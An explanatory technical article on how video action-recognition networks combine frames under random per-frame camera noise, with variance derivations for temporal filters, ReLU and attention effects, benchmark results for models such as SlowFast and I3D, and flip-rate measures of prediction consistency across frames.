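# Video action recognition under per-frame noise, and the consistency of its predictions across frames

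## How a video model turns frames into one label

Video action recognition is the task of giving a short video one label for the action it shows, such as "opening a door". The label normally comes from a fixed list, and a neural network learns to pick from that list by training on videos that people have labelled. Possible uses include robotics, driving and medicine, where the footage is seldom as clean as the training videos. Every frame from a real camera contains some random noise, and the network has to produce one label from many such frames. How accurate the label is despite the noise, and whether it stays the same from one moment to the next, depends a good deal on how the network combines the frames.

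### From camera to label

A phone that films someone opening a door for ten seconds at 30 frames per second records 300 frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical and each extra frame takes more computation, so the first step is to select a clip, which is the set of frames, usually 8 to 32, that the model uses to make one prediction. Uniform sampling spreads these frames across the whole video, while dense sampling takes them close together from one short stretch. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, sampled 32 frames uniformly. They picked a random frame near the start and stepped forward at a fixed interval, which would be about nine frames, or 0.3 seconds, for the door video. They also shrank each frame to 224 by 224 pixels.

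*A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) compared six models whose clips cover very different amounts of time. The last column below is calculated by multiplication and assumes that "frame rate" in the paper's list of settings means the gap between sampled frames, as is usual for these models.

| Model | Frames in a clip | Gap between frames | Stretch covered at 30 frames per second |
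|---|---|---|---|
| R3D (a 3D ResNet) | 8 | 8 | about 2 seconds |
| I3D | 8 | 8 | about 2 seconds |
| SlowFast | 32 | 2 | about 2 seconds |
| X3D | 16 | 5 | about 2.7 seconds |
| MViT | 16 | 4 | about 2 seconds |
| TimeSformer | 8 | 32 | about 8.5 seconds |

One TimeSformer clip takes in most of the door video. A SlowFast clip could fall entirely before the hand reaches the handle.

The network then turns pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that represent what each part of the picture contains. A convolutional network does this by sliding small filters over the image. A transformer cuts the input into patches and converts each one into a vector, or token. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses patches two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, so a 16-frame clip at 256 by 256 pixels becomes 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 tokens. Each token therefore mixes two neighbouring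 frames before any deeper layer runs. The network also encodes each token's position in time, height and width.

The model has to combine frames at some point, and any step that does this is called temporal aggregation. At the end, the model produces one raw score (a logit) for each label on the list and predicts the label with the highest score.

A single clip may miss the action, so evaluators often run the model on several clips and average the scores. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) uses eight clips from different times in each Kinetics video and three crops of each clip, which gives 24 sets of scores. If s_m(k) is the score of label k on the m-th set, the final answer is the k with the largest value of (1/24) × [s_1(k) + … + s_24(k)]. For the shorter videos in the Something-Something v2 dataset, it uses two clips and three crops, which gives six sets. Yi and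 colleagues scored just one clip per video to save computation. Their figures therefore show the effect of combining frames inside the network, but not of averaging across clips, which a deployed system might add and which is one of the main ways to cancel random noise.

### Four ways of combining frames

The simplest method runs an image model on every frame separately and averages the results. If f(x_i) is the output for frame i, the answer depends on (1/N) × [f(x_1) + … + f(x_N)], which is the same whatever the order of the frames. A clip of a door opening therefore gets the same scores when played backwards. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) state formally that when an encoder processes frames one by one, reversing a clip only reorders the tokens, so no token holds the direction of time. A later layer can still recover the direction if it has each token's position, but averaging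 discards that information.

A second approach keeps the two-dimensional image network and inserts a lightweight temporal module between its layers. The robustness literature repeatedly uses TAM, from Fan and colleagues, as an example. The image network still processes each frame, but between some layers the module adds features from neighbouring frames, using weights learned in training. Stacking several modules lets information travel further along the clip. The design is intended to add little memory and computation, and it does.

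A 3D convolution uses filters that cover a small square of pixels across several successive frames, whereas an ordinary image filter covers the square in only one. The filter's weights over time can be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which averages three frames, or (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts an earlier frame from a later one and responds to change. The network learns these weights during training. Carreira and Zisserman made I3D by extending the filters of an image network along the time axis, and 3D ResNet uses 3D filters in a different standard backbone. SlowFast runs two 3D networks in parallel, one at a low frame rate to capture what is in the scene and the other at a high frame rate to capture motion. X3D is much smaller, with 3.8 million parameters compared with I3D's 28 million in the versions that Schiappa and colleagues tested.

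Attention across frames replaces fixed filter weights with weights that depend on the content. For each token, the network compares it with other tokens, converts the similarity scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. A token on the door handle can use information from the handle's tokens in distant frames. Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation, so TimeSformer compares a patch first with patches at the same place in other frames and then with patches in its own frame. MViT pools tokens so that there are fewer to compare. Because the weights are computed from the pixels, a disturbance in the pixels can change both the weights and the values being averaged.

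### Encoders in use in 2026

Most of the models named so far date from 2017 to 2021, and they matter here because researchers tested them in the large controlled studies of noise. Newer work tends to start from a large general-purpose encoder trained on unlabelled video. Researchers freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small network on top, called a probe, to produce labels. In Assran and colleagues' protocol, the probe has four attention layers.

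The V-JEPA family from Meta is probably the most visible line of such encoders. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced the first version. V-JEPA 2 followed in 2025 with more than a million hours of training video, and V-JEPA 2.1 came out in March 2026. Training hides parts of a video and asks the network to predict the features of the hidden parts, rather than their pixels, from the visible parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the full video and supplies the target features. *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues this training on footage of robot-assisted surgery, explains that predicting features spares the model from reconstructing glints and smoke that nobody could infer. V-JEPA 2.1 also adds a loss on the visible parts. The "corrupted" input in descriptions of the method has missing patches, not pixel noise, so the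 training objective alone doesn't establish how well these encoders handle grainy footage.

Other encoders learn from different targets. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compares two V-JEPA models with VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels, and VideoPrism, which combines masked prediction with matching videos to text. New systems still build on both V-JEPA generations. Kim and colleagues attach a language model to a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder that takes 32 frames as input, and *MV-JEPA* (2026) adapts V-JEPA encoders to relate different views of a scene.

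Frame-by-frame processing is still used in practice, as well as being a baseline. Assran and colleagues noted in 2025 that most language models that answer questions about video relied on image encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, applied to each frame independently.

### What the datasets require

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. Kinetics-400 has 400 action classes, each with at least 400 videos of about ten seconds. UCF101 has about 13,000 videos in 101 classes, and HMDB51 has about 7,000 in 51. Something-Something v2 (SSv2) has 174 classes and 220,847 short videos of people doing basic things with everyday objects.

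On the first three datasets, appearance is often enough to identify the action. A swimming pool makes swimming likely, however the swimmer's arms move. Mur-Labadia and colleagues describe Kinetics as mainly a test of appearance, because a single frame is enough to predict many of its classes. SSv2 backgrounds provide fewer clues, and the dataset contains pairs such as pushing something to the left and pushing something to the right. Some of its actions become a different action when the video is played backwards. Kim and colleagues give the example of a rice cooker, where the same frames show someone opening it when played in one order and closing it when played in reverse.

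Results on clean video support this difference. In Assran and colleagues' comparison, the image encoder SigLIP2 and the largest V-JEPA 2 model both score 87.3% on Kinetics, but on SSv2 SigLIP2 scores 49.9% and V-JEPA 2 scores 77.3%. The paper warns that the two encoders learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading frames together. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) isolate it better in *W2Rep*. They gave one frozen encoder the same eight frames, first separately, with the features averaged afterwards, and then together, with attention across frames. Reading the frames together raised accuracy from 12.6% to 25.4% on SSv2, but only from 51.4% to 56.6% on UCF101. The scores are low, partly because the encoder learned from SSv2 alone and stayed frozen, but the contrast between datasets is hard to attribute to a difference in encoders.

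Some of SSv2 may be solvable without motion. In the comparison above, an image encoder classified nearly half of the clips correctly, although its probe received the features of all the frames and could compare them. The system was therefore partly an image model and partly a temporal one, because the encoder processed each frame alone but the layers above it did not. Any comparison of "image" and "temporal" models needs to specify where each model combines information from different frames.

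Reversal needs similar care because it can change the correct label. Schiappa and colleagues include playing frames backwards among their perturbations, along with noise and blur. Reversing a Kinetics video of someone playing the violin doesn't change the label, but a reversed SSv2 video of pushing something left may show a different action, so a model that changes its answer may be right. Among the encoders that Alrasheed and colleagues tested, the V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch to the opposite action.

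### Noise, and how it differs from an attack

A corruption is any non-malicious degradation of the input, such as blur, rain or lost data. Noise is a corruption that changes individual pixels at random. Schiappa and colleagues use four types of noise, each at five levels of severity.

Gaussian noise adds a random amount, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, to each pixel. It simulates the grain a camera produces in low light, when the signal is weak and random fluctuations in the electronics become visible.

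Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons, and two equal exposures of the same scene collect slightly different numbers of them. The count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the typical fluctuation is the square root of the expected count. The count for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, while an average of 100 photons varies by about 10, or 10%. Dark scenes are therefore grainier relative to their brightness.

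Impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, sets scattered pixels to extreme values and leaves the others unchanged. It imitates bit errors, in which a stored or transmitted 0 becomes a 1, and does so reasonably well for raw pixel values. Compressed video stores many frames partly as changes from other frames, so a bit error can damage a series of frames. Yi and colleagues model bit errors in transmission as a separate type of corruption.

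Speckle noise grows in proportion to a pixel's brightness, so a pixel of value x becomes x + x·n, where n is random. Ultrasound, radar and laser images have this noise because reflected waves interfere with one another.

Whether the noise pattern changes over time matters as much as its type. Shot noise is independent per-frame noise, because the photon fluctuations in one exposure don't predict those in the next. A stuck pixel produces shared noise, which has the same pattern in every frame of the clip. Yi and colleagues classify shot noise as a "spatial" corruption because each frame's noise depends on that frame alone, but a model that compares frames can still mistake the flicker between them for change in the scene.

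None of these processes depends on the model. An adversarial perturbation does, because an attacker computes it to make a particular model fail, often keeping it too faint for a person to notice. Yi and colleagues define corruption robustness as average-case performance, the probability that the model is right when both the video and the corruption are drawn at random from those that occur naturally. Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure, the share of videos that the model still labels correctly under every change up to some permitted size. A model can do well on average and still have a poor worst case, since random corruption may almost never produce the one pattern that makes it fail. In video, an attacker can also coordinate changes across all the frames so that they reinforce one another when the network combines them, whereas independent noise isn't coordinated across frames.

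## What independent noise does when frames are combined

Subtracting one frame of a still scene from the next removes the picture, which is the same in both, and leaves only noise. Averaging the two frames keeps the picture and reduces the noise. A video network's temporal filters can do either, so one filter can reduce the same noise that another amplifies.

### Averaging and subtracting

Take a single pixel position across successive frames. The camera records s_i + n_i in frame i, where s_i is the clean brightness and n_i is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation σ, gives the typical size of the noise. A temporal filter multiplies each recorded value by a weight and adds the results, so the noise in its output is

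w_1·n_1 + w_2·n_2 + … + w_N·n_N.

Multiplying a random quantity by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add. For independent per-frame noise, the output noise therefore has variance

σ² × (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_N²).

Shared noise puts the same value n in every frame. The output noise is then n times the sum of the weights, and its variance is

σ² × (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N)².

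A negative weight can cancel a positive one in the second formula but not in the first, where squaring makes every term positive.

| Filter weights | What the filter computes | Factor on the variance of independent noise | Factor on the variance of shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | average of three frames | 1/3 | 1 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | change across two frame steps | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −2, 1) | whether the change is speeding up | 6 | 0 |
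| (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | average of three frames minus the average of the three before | 2/3 | 0 |

Averaging three frames cuts the variance of independent noise to a third but leaves shared noise unchanged. Taking the simple difference between two frames removes shared noise but doubles the variance of independent noise.

Suppose a moving edge raises a pixel's brightness from 100 to 106 to 112 over three frames, and each frame carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The averaging filter outputs 106 with noise of about 5.8. The difference filter outputs 12, the true change, with noise of about 14. The brightness is still easy to read, but the noise in the difference is larger than the change caused by the motion.

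The factor of 2 alone matters little, because a network can rescale its weights. The filter (−1/2, 0, 1/2) multiplies the variance by only 1/2, but it also halves the response to motion. Rescaling doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio, which is poor for differences mainly because the change between nearby frames is usually much smaller than the brightness itself. Sampling frames closer together lowers the ratio further, because the object moves less between them while the noise stays the same size.

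Motion filters can recover some of the loss by smoothing first. The last filter in the table compares two three-frame averages. On a pixel that brightens steadily by 6 per frame, it outputs 18 with noise of about 8, which is a much better ratio than 12 to 14. However, the movement has to continue for six frames, so a quick tap or a reversal partly averages away. *Rank Pooling*, an older method that represents a video by learning to put its frames in order, also works on smoothed frame features. *Rank Pooling for Action Recognition* (2015) explains that features taken from independent frames can vary so much that the ranking step picks up undesirable temporal patterns. Smoothing over neighbouring pixels helps too. If noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging a 3 by 3 square before subtracting cuts the difference filter's factor from 2 to 2/9, though it also blurs fine detail.

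These factors are exact for a fixed linear filter. They describe well the first layer of a 3D convolutional network, up to the first nonlinear step, but describe the deeper layers only roughly.

### Noise that is partly shared

Real noise often lies between the two extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in two frames, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the frame difference is

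σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Subtracting one frame from another leaves a noise variance of 2σ² at ρ = 0, σ² at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 1. If every pair of frames has the same correlation ρ, averaging N frames instead leaves a variance of σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N], which never drops below ρσ² however large N is. With 32 frames and ρ = 0.1, the variance is about 0.13σ², four times the 0.03σ² that fully independent noise would leave. Even a small shared component can therefore make up most of the noise left after averaging.

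Camera engineers use both subtraction and averaging to distinguish temporal noise from the fixed pattern that arises because pixels differ slightly in offset and sensitivity. The European Machine Vision Association's *Standard for Characterization of Image Sensors and Cameras* (2021) describes the method. The tester takes two images at the same exposure and subtracts one from the other, which cancels the fixed pattern. The difference has twice the variance of the temporal noise, so the tester divides that variance by two. To measure the fixed pattern instead, the tester averages the images. Documentation from Imatest, which makes image-testing software, gives the standard's calculation for L images, in which averaging cuts the variance of independent noise to 1/L and leaves the fixed pattern unchanged.

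The standard assumes that the noise in one image is statistically independent of the noise in the next, and it excludes cameras whose processing, such as denoising, breaks its noise assumptions. Many consumer cameras do denoise. A denoiser that blends successive frames leaves noise that is weaker but correlated over time, so a formula with ρ = 0 would overstate both the flicker and how much more noise later averaging could remove. The size of this effect depends on the spacing between sampled frames. Blending correlates frames that are close together, so the noise may be almost uncorrelated when a model samples every 32nd frame, whereas a stuck pixel is the same at any spacing.

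Whether noise is effectively shared between frames also depends on movement in the scene. A fixed pattern stays at the same pixels while a hand moves across them. A filter that compares the same pixel in two frames cancels the pattern, but a feature that follows the hand compares different pixels, whose pattern values are unrelated, so the noise is effectively independent for that feature. Noise can also move with the scene. *Selective, Interpretable, and Motion Consistent Privacy Attribute Obfuscation for Action Recognition* (2024) uses such noise to hide people's appearance. It warps one random image forward along the motion estimated from the original video, so that single frames reveal little but the moving pattern still carries the action. The paper rejects masking each frame independently, on the grounds that this would destroy the actors' motion too.

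### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging removes noise only if the noise has a mean of zero when it is averaged. Most networks apply a nonlinear function before averaging. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative inputs with 0.

Consider a unit whose clean input is −1, so that it outputs 0 and signals that its feature is absent. Now add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the input. On about 31% of frames the noisy input is above zero and the unit outputs something positive. On the others it outputs 0, and it can't go below 0 to compensate. If Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and φ its height, the mean output is

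−1 × Φ(−0.5) + 2 × φ(0.5) = −0.309 + 0.704 ≈ 0.40.

The output varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of about 0.83. Averaging 32 independent frames divides that by √32, to about 0.15, but the mean stays at 0.40, which is wrong. Averaging more frames would reduce the spread further without correcting the mean.

The result depends on whether the network averages before or after the ReLU. If it averages the 32 inputs first, their noise falls to about 0.35, the averaged input is almost always negative, and the mean output is below 0.001. An image model whose outputs are averaged at the end does not avoid the shift this way, because each frame passes through every ReLU before any averaging. A network that averages over time in its early layers can avoid part of the shift.

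The size of the shift depends on the unit's clean input. With the same noise, the shift is about 0.80 for a unit whose clean input is exactly 0, and about 0.001 for one whose clean input is 6, because that input almost never crosses zero. The shift is always upward, so noise makes many weak or absent features look slightly present and leaves strong ones nearly unchanged. The next layer can't repair this by subtracting a constant, since the right correction varies with the clean input and the noise level.

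For motion filters, the two effects combine. In the drifting-edge example, the difference filter's output had noise of about 14. On a pixel where nothing moves, the clean output is 0, but a ReLU after the filter turns the flicker into a mean output of about 5.6. On the pixel with a true change of 12, the mean output is about 13.6. The noise therefore shrinks the gap between moving and still pixels from 12 to about 8, and averaging over the clip doesn't restore it. A network could learn to ignore small changes, but a threshold high enough to reject noise of 14 would also reject much of the real motion.

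Cameras have a similar nonlinearity, because a pixel value can't fall below 0 or exceed the maximum. For a dark pixel with a clean value of 5 and noise of 10, clipping at 0 raises the mean to about 7, so even a direct average of the pixels converges to the wrong brightness. At the bright end, EMVA defines a camera's saturation point so that clipping is too minor to bias the mean or variance.

### Voting over frames

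An image model can also classify a video by majority vote, labeling each frame separately and choosing the most frequent label. Suppose there are two classes, nine frames, and errors that are independent from frame to frame. If each frame's label is right with probability 0.6, the chance that at least five are right is about 73%. If the probability is 0.4, the chance is about 27%. Voting therefore raises accuracy when per-frame accuracy is above one half and lowers it when per-frame accuracy is below one half. The effect grows with more frames, and with 33 the two figures become about 88% and 12%.

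With more than two classes, the right label can win with less than half of the frames, because it only has to beat the runner-up. A frame accuracy of 40% is enough if the wrong answers are spread over many labels, but not if noise causes 45% of the frames to be given the same wrong label, such as "cleaning a window" instead of "opening a door".

The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. Frames at the same noise level have different noise patterns, but they show the same hand and door under the same light, and the noise shifts their features in the same way on average. Whatever makes one frame hard to classify at that noise level therefore usually makes the others hard too.

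Suppose that the 60% average comes from two kinds of video. In two-thirds of the videos, each frame is right 80% of the time, and in the other third, only 20% of the time. A vote over nine frames is then right for 66% of videos overall, not 73%, because it is nearly always right in the first group and nearly always wrong in the second. Adding frames can't raise the accuracy past 67%, the share of videos where most frames are right. Over the whole collection, the correctness of two frames from the same video has a correlation of 1/3, even though their noise patterns are independent.

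Randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial perturbations, closely resembles frame voting. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines the smoothed classifier as one that returns the label an ordinary image classifier gives most often when the same image receives many random Gaussian corruptions. Frame voting would do the same on a perfectly still scene, but with far fewer votes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), which adds noise to the network's weights as well as to the image, uses 10,000 noisy copies to estimate the vote for each ImageNet picture. That many copies give a label's share of the votes to within about half a percentage point, compared with about nine points for 32 frames.

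Experiments on still images make it hard to argue that a large enough vote cures noise. Taking 10,000 votes would remove frame errors if they were due only to chance, but *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) notes that the standard accuracy of a smoothed classifier falls as the noise level rises. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) suggests that this happens because, at some noise levels, smoothing shrinks the set of functions that the classifier can represent, and it supports this with theory and image-classification experiments. Suppose a class occupies a strip one unit wide, with another class on both sides, and the noise has a standard deviation of one unit. Even an image at the centre of the strip stays inside it only 38% of the time, so a large vote goes to the other class. These experiments don't measure how strongly errors correlate in video.

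### What attention and normalisation change

An attention head takes a weighted average of the tokens, with positive weights. If the weights were fixed, independent noise in the tokens would keep between 1/N of its variance (with equal weight on all N frames) and all of it (with all the weight on one frame). Noise shared by all the frames would not be reduced. A single head can't subtract one frame from another through its weights alone, but the network can do so one step later, by giving two heads opposite signs or by subtracting an average from the token's earlier value. Transformers can therefore build difference filters too, and an encoder such as V-JEPA 2, whose patches span two frames, can build them in its first step.

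In practice the weights depend on the noisy tokens, and a token can attend to itself too much. The score between two tokens is their dot product. A token's score with itself includes the squares of its noise components, which raise the score, while the products of noise from two different frames average to zero. For example, if eight frames have tokens that are identical apart from noise, with 64 components each, a noise variance of 0.25 per component and the usual division by √64, the noise raises a token's score with itself by 2 on average. If nothing else changes, the token's weight on itself rises from 1/8 to about 0.51, and the share of the noise variance that survives rises from 0.125 to about 0.30, as if the head were averaging only three or four frames. These figures apply if the network compares tokens directly. A trained network first passes them through learned matrices, which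 could strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect.

Attention also introduces a bias similar to the ReLU's. The same noise can raise a token's weight and alter its value, and when two quantities are correlated, the mean of their product differs from the product of their means. So zero-mean noise in the tokens can produce noise with a nonzero mean in the attention output.

Normalisation layers rescale features to a standard range, and the two common kinds respond differently to noise. Batch normalisation, usual in convolutional networks, normally stores each feature's mean and standard deviation during training and applies them unchanged afterwards, so it doesn't remove a shift caused by noise. If a unit's output had a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean training videos, the ReLU shift of 0.40 moves it by 0.8 standard deviations on every frame. Layer normalisation, usual in transformers, recalculates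 the mean and standard deviation from each token. This removes a shift common to all the token's features, but not one that varies between features. It also shrinks the signal when noise adds variance. If the noise has as much variance as the signal, the layer divides by a number √2 times larger than on a clean frame, which leaves about 71% of the signal. Averaging can't undo this because the signal shrinks by the same factor in every frame at that noise level.

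These results are all derived from idealised tokens and features. They show that attention doesn't automatically average noise away, but they can't show which effect is largest in a trained transformer.

### What researchers have measured in trained networks

A direct test of the derivation would run one network twice on the same videos, first with a single noise pattern on all frames and then with a fresh pattern of equal strength on each frame, and compare the accuracy. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) reports a fairly similar test, but it uses blur and local warping instead of pixel noise and measures features instead of labels. Fréchet video distance (FVD) scores video generators. It passes two sets of videos through a network, usually I3D, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each set of features, and calculates the distance between the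 two distributions.

One set of videos had the same distortion in every frame of a clip, and the other had a distortion redrawn for each frame. Redrawing the distortion raised the I3D-based distance from the clean videos by 15.9% on Kinetics-400, 14.0% on SSv2 and between 3.6% and 35.7% over all six datasets. The individual frames were about equally damaged in both sets, since an equivalent distance calculated on single frames differed by at most 1.1%. The I3D-based distance is therefore sensitive to flicker, but most of it comes from damage that is also present without flicker.

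Under warping, the features of VideoMAE-v2, a transformer, showed an increase about five times as large as I3D's. The version fine-tuned on SSv2 was also at least three times as sensitive as the one fine-tuned on Kinetics-710. This second comparison is more informative for action recognition because the two versions share an architecture and first stage of training, and differ mainly in whether their labels require motion. The result fits the idea that learning to recognize motion makes a network more responsive to changes between frames. It also fits Yi and colleagues' conjecture that per-frame noise adds false temporal information during training. However, warping differs from noise in that it displaces parts of the picture, so redrawing the warp for each frame directly creates apparent movement.

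Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, rebuilt the test on 2,048 clips from UCF101 and split the distance by direction in feature space, separating appearance directions, which respond to the distortion itself, from flicker directions, which respond to the added flicker. With motion blur, the ten leading appearance directions accounted for 66% of I3D's distance and the ten leading flicker directions for 27%. For VideoMAE-v2, the figures were 18% and 61%. The two groups overlap, so the percentages can count some of the same distance. The ratio of I3D's distance with flicker to its distance without flicker also fell from 1.41 at the mildest severity to 1.07 at the harshest. Heavy blur therefore moves I3D's features mostly by distorting individual frames, and its variation over time adds little.

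An earlier test, in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues, 2018), blended frames with random Gaussian pixel noise in proportions from 15% to 75%. As the proportion rose, I3D's features moved further from those of the clean frames. The test had no condition with the same noise pattern on every frame, so its result can't separate the effect of flicker from that of damage to the individual frames.

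A network with filters that amplify noise may also make little use of them when it chooses a label. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D remained robust on Kinetics-400 when the frames of a clip were made uniform or shuffled within short chunks. If a model can recognize the action without the motion, false motion from noise probably harms it less. The amplification should matter more on SSv2, where recognizing actions depends more on motion.

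The evidence that differences cancel shared disturbances is weaker. *Learning from Temporal Gradient for Semi-supervised Action Recognition* (2021) trains a model with temporal gradients (frame differences) on UCF101, with labels for 20% of the videos. Converting the test videos to greyscale, which alters every frame in the same way, lowered this model's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points and the baseline's by 28.0. Brightness changes lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 1.9 points, and contrast changes by 0.8 and 1.0. The model's advantage over the baseline follows roughly the order theory predicts, since a constant brightness offset vanishes in a difference while a contrast change rescales it. But the model was also much more accurate on clean video, at 76.1% against 54.1%, so it may just have learned generally better features.

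Accuracy under real per-frame noise only partly fits the derivation, which suggests that SlowFast should be the most fragile model because it has a separate motion pathway. In Yi and colleagues' tests, SlowFast kept the smallest share of its clean accuracy under shot noise on both datasets, falling from 69.2% to 33.4% on their Kinetics subset. Schiappa and colleagues also found it weakest on SSv2, where it kept only 12% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 42% for I3D and 46% for TimeSformer. Closely spaced frames could explain part of the SSv2 result, but Yi and colleagues gave every model 32 uniformly sampled frames and SlowFast still came last. However, X3D, which also relies on 3D convolutions, kept 57% in Schiappa and colleagues' SSv2 test, more than TimeSformer. Temporal filters alone therefore don't make a model fragile, and neither comparison shows which part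 of SlowFast fails.

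## How to measure agreement between predictions across frames

Accuracy doesn't show how a model's errors fall over time. Suppose an image model labels ten successive frames of a video, the true label is A throughout, and the model's answers are

A A B A A A C A A A.

Suppose a model labels eight of ten consecutive frames correctly as action A, and each of its two errors falls between correct frames. A system that waits for all ten frames and takes a majority vote gets the right answer. A system that acts on each frame as it arrives makes two mistakes, and at 30 frames per second its label changes four times in a third of a second. Measures of agreement over time describe this flicker. They differ in which frames they compare and whether they use the true label, so they can rank the same models differently.

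### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of compared frames on which the predicted label differs. The most direct version compares each frame with the one before it. For a sequence of frames x_1, …, x_n, with f(x_j) as the label of frame j, it is

[number of j from 2 to n for which f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1})] / (n − 1).

The example has nine neighbouring pairs. The label changes four times, going into and out of B and then into and out of C, so the flip rate is 4/9.

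Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) proposed this measure in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, along with a test set called ImageNet-P. They turned each ImageNet validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of mild change. In eight of these, each frame slightly alters the previous one, for instance by shifting the picture sideways by one pixel. For these eight kinds, they compared the predictions for consecutive frames and averaged over all the images.

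The sequences with Gaussian and shot noise work differently. The first frame is the clean image, and every later frame is the same image with new, faint noise. Since no noisy frame develops from the one before it, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each of them with the first frame instead:

[number of j from 2 to n for which f(x_j) ≠ f(x_1)] / (n − 1).

This gives 2/9 for the ten labels above, because only B and C differ from the first A. A noise sequence is in effect a video of a still scene with independent noise in each frame.

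The disagreement rate between neighbouring noisy frames isn't on the same scale as the rate between noisy frames and their clean versions. If each noisy frame independently gets label A with probability 0.8 and labels B and C with probability 0.1 each, two neighbouring frames disagree with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34, while a noisy frame disagrees with a clean frame labelled A with probability 0.20. When errors are rare, the rate between neighbours is about twice as large, because each isolated error disagrees with both the frame before it and the frame after it.

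The two rates differ more when noise pushes every noisy frame towards the same wrong label, as the upward shift from ReLUs can. The labels might then be A B B B B B B B B B, with the clean frame first. The consecutive flip rate is only 1/9, but the rate of disagreement with the clean frame is 9/9. Comparing each noisy frame with the clean one therefore detects a bias that averaging does not remove and that comparing neighbouring frames mostly misses.

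Hendrycks and Dietterich call the share of frames on which a model's label changes the "flip probability". Their "flip rate" is that share divided by the share for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Dividing by AlexNet's share keeps the harder perturbations from dominating an average. AlexNet changed its label on 23.65% of frames with Gaussian noise and 30.06% of frames with shot noise. ResNet-50's flip rates were 59% and 58%, so it changed its label on about 14% and 17% of those frames. Its flip rate averaged 58.0% over all ten perturbations, which is relative to AlexNet and does not mean that its label changed on 58% of frames.

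Top-five distance measures how much the five highest-ranked labels change places between frames, and it can give a different result from the flip rate. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19, another image network, lowered its average relative flip rate from 66.9% to 65.1% but raised its relative top-five distance from 78.6% to 80.5%.

### Steady but wrong

Neither version of the flip rate uses the true label, so a model that predicts B for ten frames in a row gets a perfect score even if the true label is A. Worst-frame accuracy uses the true label and counts a group of similar frames as correct only if the model labels every frame correctly. The table applies all of these measures to five sequences whose true label is A.

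| Predicted labels | Accuracy | Flip rate, consecutive | Flip rate, against first frame | Worst-frame accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B A A A C A A A | 8/10 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 0 | right |
| A A A A A A A A B C | 8/10 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 | right |
| B A A A A A C A A A | 8/10 | 3/9 | 9/9 | 0 | right |
| A B B B B B B B B B | 1/10 | 1/9 | 9/9 | 0 | wrong |
| B B B B B B B B B B | 0/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong |

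The first two sequences contain the same labels in a different order, and grouping the errors halves the consecutive flip rate. In the third, the first frame is misclassified, so every later frame counts as a flip even though eight of them are classified correctly. This can happen in ImageNet-P too, since ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of the clean images.

Real models can also be steadier but less accurate than others. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compares versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. The version trained on adversarial perturbations had an average flip rate of 33.3% of AlexNet's, compared with 58.0% for the standard version, but its accuracy on clean images was 63.9% rather than 76.1%, and it was also less accurate on corrupted images. The version trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another, was more accurate on clean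 images than the standard version, at 78.6%, but no steadier, with a flip rate of 58.6% of AlexNet's.

Heavy noise can make a model repeat the same error. When Schiappa and colleagues added noise to SSv2 at severity 4, SlowFast labeled most of the videos "Showing something next to something". A model that does this would seldom change its prediction during a video.

One way to avoid mistaking consistency for accuracy is to sort pairs of neighbouring frames into three groups: both labels correct, labels that differ, and the same wrong label twice. In the first sequence in the table, five pairs are correct, four have labels that differ and none repeats a wrong label. In the sequence of ten Bs, all nine pairs repeat the same wrong label.

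### Worst-frame accuracy on real video

Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues (2021), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, looked for flicker in unaltered video rather than in altered still images like those in ImageNet-P. From each of 3,139 videos, they took a random anchor frame and up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Four annotators compared every neighbour with its anchor and removed those with significant motion, a different background or a marked change in blur. They looked at one pair at a time, because people who see a whole group of frames can miss large changes. They removed about a fifth of the pairs, leaving a median of 20 similar frames per anchor.

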